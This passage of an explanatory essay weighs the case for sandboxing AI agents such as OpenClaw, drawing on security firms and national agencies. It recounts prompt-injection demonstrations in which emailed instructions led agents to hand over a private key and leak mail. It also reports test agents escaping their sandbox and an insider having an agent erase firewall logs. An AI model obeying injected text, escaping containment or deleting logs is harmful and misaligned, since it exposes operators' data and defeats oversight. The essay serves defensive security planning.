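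The more serious objection is that a sandbox on the laptop limits only part of the agent's authority. Kaspersky describes two demonstrations of this. Matvey Kukuy, the head of Archestra.AI, sent an email containing a prompt injection to a mailbox linked to OpenClaw and asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key from the computer. William Peltomäki, a Reddit user, emailed himself instructions that made his agent leak other emails without asking for confirmation. A sandbox that didn't contain the key would have stopped the first attack but not the second, because the agent needed access to the mailbox to do its job.

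Damage to accounts can also outlast the sandbox. In an attack scenario Microsoft describes, a malicious skill steals login tokens, and the attacker uses them through the services' normal interfaces, where the activity looks like legitimate automation. The attacker may then create an OAuth consent, a standing permission that lets another app into the account without the password. Deleting the virtual machine doesn't withdraw that consent, so Microsoft advises companies to plan to review consents and replace credentials as well as rebuild the machine.

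So a sandbox alone isn't enough, but it still protects the files and keys on the laptop, and other measures can protect the accounts. IMDA recommends giving the agent only a placeholder for each access key. A separate program outside the agent's control inserts the real key into each request, so the agent never has the key and can't leak it. The agent can still misuse the account through that program, and Peltomäki's attack would still have worked. Preventing such misuse requires a login with fewer permissions.

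### Sandboxes fail, and operators relax

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a flaw in their sandbox and escaped, according to *Cyber roundup*, a bulletin from the British accountancy body ICAEW. Progress in AI therefore has mixed effects on the argument for sandboxing. A newer model is less likely to follow malicious instructions in an invoice, but it may be better at escaping the sandbox if it does follow them.

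IMDA warns that basic isolation with Docker or a virtual machine may not be enough, but the reason it gives, a shared kernel, applies only to containers.

The premise is false if "holds" means "never fails", but an imperfect sandbox is still useful because it gives an attacker a second barrier to get through. If one attack in 100 manipulates the model, and one in 100 of those also breaks the sandbox, one in 10,000 reaches the rest of the laptop. The real rate would probably be higher, since an attacker skilled enough to manipulate the model may also be good at breaking sandboxes. Turner reports that the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their settings.

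Operators can guard against some of the less dramatic failures. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that a command explicitly assigned to a sandbox fails if no sandbox is set up, instead of running on the host. Operators can run `openclaw sandbox explain` to see the limits in force. IMDA recommends testing the limits with requests that they should block.

False confidence is harder to test for. An operator who feels protected by a sandbox may connect more accounts or stop reading approval prompts. But if the sandbox prevents 90 per cent of the loss from each failure, the operator would have to take ten times as much risk to cancel the benefit.

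Some relaxation of oversight is intentional. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox that lets Claude Code run most shell commands without asking, because the operating system enforces the user's limits on every command and any process it starts. Paid testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so replacing approval prompts with an enforced limit is probably an improvement. That would change if the operator also stopped requiring approval for payments and outgoing email, which the sandbox doesn't make safer.

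### An assistant that reaches everything

People install OpenClaw because it can use their files, messages and logins. IMDA calls the trade-off between safety and helpfulness inherent, since a personal assistant needs broad access and autonomy to be useful. A sandboxed agent can do little with a broad request such as "sort out my computer". It can't use the browser in which the operator is already logged in, and it can't tidy the Pictures folder unless the operator shares it.

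The invoice task, however, needs a mailbox, a model and one folder, and none of these has to be on the operator's main computer. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes Moltworker, a reference design from the internet company Cloudflare. Moltworker runs OpenClaw in a small cloud virtual machine that disappears when the task ends. Separate storage preserves data between sessions, which is convenient, but it could also preserve a hostile note in the agent's memory.

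OpenClaw has a similar feature for programming, called cloud workers. The agent works on a throwaway machine with credentials that expire after ten minutes, and the gateway handles its calls to the model. The machine never holds a lasting login for the model provider or GitHub.

The premise therefore holds for much office work and programming, but fails when the job is to fix the main computer itself.

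### A safe default or a ban on main computers

The argument can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak one is that the sandbox should be on by default, but the operator may turn it off. The strong one is that nobody should run such an agent on their main computer, where they keep their everyday files and logins.

| Premise | What the weak conclusion needs | What the strong conclusion needs |
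|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes fails | Failures are common enough to justify a precaution | Failures are common or costly enough that no operator should accept the risk |
| The operator can't fully check the code | Helpful, but unreliable models are reason enough | The same, though hidden flaws strengthen the case for a separate machine |
| Authority limits the damage | A large share of that authority is on the host | The same |
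| An outside limit holds | It usually holds | Limits on the main computer fail too often, but a separate machine is safe enough |
| The agent stays useful | Many people can work within the default limits | The remaining tasks aren't worth the risk for anybody |

The strong conclusion depends partly on doubting the fourth premise. If a sandbox on the main computer were completely reliable, there would be little reason to buy a second computer. The strong conclusion also makes no exception for people whose work doesn't fit inside the limit.

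The weak conclusion is easier to defend because it leaves that decision to the operator. It mainly protects people who never change their settings. IMDA similarly says that accepting the risks of broad access should be a deliberate choice rather than the result of overlooked default settings.

### OpenClaw's maintainers and the security firms

OpenClaw's maintainers have not adopted even the weak conclusion for agents with only one user. As of September 2026, their documentation described OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted operator and left companies to configure stricter limits themselves. In his post for OpenClaw, Steinberger acknowledges that nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default, but his advice to turn on sandboxing is for groups and companies.

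The usefulness of broad access is a better defence of the current default than having one trusted operator, which doesn't prevent prompt injection or mistakes. This defence is stronger for experts than for newcomers. A maintainer known as Shadow warned early in 2026 that OpenClaw was too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line, but version 2.0 has since made it easier for them to install.

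The project's *Security* page, as of November 2026, nevertheless describes OpenClaw's defaults as "conservative". Its examples, such as local-only connections and pairing codes, concern who can reach the agent. Those defaults are fairly strict, but the ones governing what the agent can do once it has a task are much looser.

Microsoft's researchers consider OpenClaw unsuitable for a standard personal or work computer, and say the right decision for most environments may be not to use it. For anyone who does, they recommend a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with accounts created for the agent and no sensitive data. Kaspersky tells hobbyists to use a spare computer or a rented server. Sophos says even companies with deep security experience will probably find OpenClaw hard to configure safely.

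CyberArk's *How autonomous AI agents like OpenClaw are reshaping enterprise identity security* is closer to the weak conclusion. It recommends read-only containers or a dedicated virtual machine, with lists of the commands and folders the agent may use. All four companies sell security products, and Microsoft's post matches each precaution to Microsoft products. That is a reason to be wary of their more alarming language, but nobody needs to buy their software to follow the advice to use a spare computer with an empty account.

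### What national agencies recommend

The broadest official statement is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. The guidance is for organisations using any kind of AI agent, and it advises them never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this strictly couldn't give an agent its invoices, even in a sandbox.

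The NCSC's August advice came closer to making sandboxing a general rule, but press accounts differ on how far it went. According to Turner, agents should always run in a sandbox that controls which local and network resources they can reach. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommended robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments. The advice was mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy, and the NCSC planned to replace it with formal guidance.

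The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) tells individuals not to install the standard version on devices that hold sensitive data. It gives organisations a longer list of precautions, including separate credentials, a filter on outgoing connections and human approval for irreversible actions.

These recommendations are not fully independent of one another. Microsoft and Tencent contributed practical experience to IMDA's guide, and the Cyber Security Agency took its advice from that guide. *OpenClaw* (2026), by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, repeats Microsoft's recommendations. The agreement shows that several governments found the reasoning convincing, but it doesn't amount to several independent tests of that reasoning.

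### The Chinese restrictions

Chinese authorities issued several warnings and restrictions in March 2026. On 10 March, the national computer emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). A day later, a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which included using official updates, limiting exposure to the internet and granting only the privileges needed (Caixin, 2026, *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw*).

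State bodies faced stricter limits. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes notices to government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks. Some staff could not install OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required prior approval, so the Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* overstates how uniform the policy was. The ministry didn't immediately answer Bloomberg's questions.

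The five premises don't fully explain these restrictions. Bloomberg also cites Beijing's concern about foreign access to data and losing control of an important technology. Meanwhile, local governments in cities such as Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies to start-ups that built on OpenClaw.

On 22 March the emergency team and an industry association published guidelines for the wider public. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that they advised individuals to use a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a properly isolated container, and to avoid everyday work computers. Microsoft's position is similar. A related alert claimed that default configurations allowed access from any internet address. That differs from the local-only default OpenClaw now documents for ordinary installations, but resembles the default for its container images, which accept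 connections from other machines. An operator who chooses a container for safety therefore has to check that setting.

### Three operators

The same sandbox is worth different amounts to a hobbyist with a spare machine, a freelancer with client data and a company.

| | Hobbyist | Freelancer | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thing at risk | The accounts connected to the agent | Clients' files and correspondence | Many people's data and shared systems |
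| Most useful boundary | The spare machine | A separate virtual machine and mailbox | A separate machine and identity for each agent |
| Cost of avoiding the main computer | Almost none | Moderate | Mostly administration |
| What a sandbox leaves exposed | Connected accounts and, without network limits, other devices at home | Whatever the agent receives for its task | Every service the agent may change |

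The spare machine already gives the hobbyist most of the protection a sandbox would. Kaspersky recommends isolating it from the rest of the network and connecting it only to throwaway messaging accounts. If the agent damages the machine, the hobbyist can wipe it and start again. Microsoft suggests backing up the agent's working folder, without its credentials, to make rebuilding quicker. The backup should date from before the agent was compromised, or it may restore malicious instructions saved in the agent's memory. The spare machine offers less protection once the hobbyist connects a real mailbox, because the most valuable thing the agent can reach is then no longer on that machine.

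The freelancer can't use only throwaway accounts, since clients write to her real address. She could have her mail provider forward messages containing "invoice" to a second mailbox, and give the agent only the login for that mailbox. A successful injection could then leak or delete the forwarded copies, but it couldn't reach her other correspondence or most password-reset links. The model provider would still receive the invoices unless she used a local model.

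Even if the agent does nothing harmful, she has another reason to keep it off her main computer. ThaiCERT cites research by the security firm Hudson Rock, which found that password-stealing malware can take OpenClaw's configuration files and keys from infected machines. A sandbox around the agent's commands doesn't protect those files from other malware on the host. ThaiCERT also reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned organisations against using experimental agents like OpenClaw on systems with sensitive data. The same concern applies to a freelancer who works alone, because a leak would harm her clients just as much.

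Employees can install OpenClaw themselves, so a company may have the problem before it makes any decision about the agent. Microsoft therefore tells companies to start by finding out where OpenClaw is running and which accounts it uses. OpenClaw's default matters most for these unofficial installations, since a company that deploys the agent deliberately can choose its own settings.

Even a well-contained agent can do harm with access its company meant it to have. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent can write almost anywhere on the company's devices, so it does both. A sandbox that allowed the same access would not prevent this, which is why the agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs.

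A company also needs to be able to stop an agent quickly. According to Turner, the NCSC points out that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and recommends being able to cut off its network access and its connection to the model. It suggests running the first experiments in office hours, when somebody is there to stop the agent.
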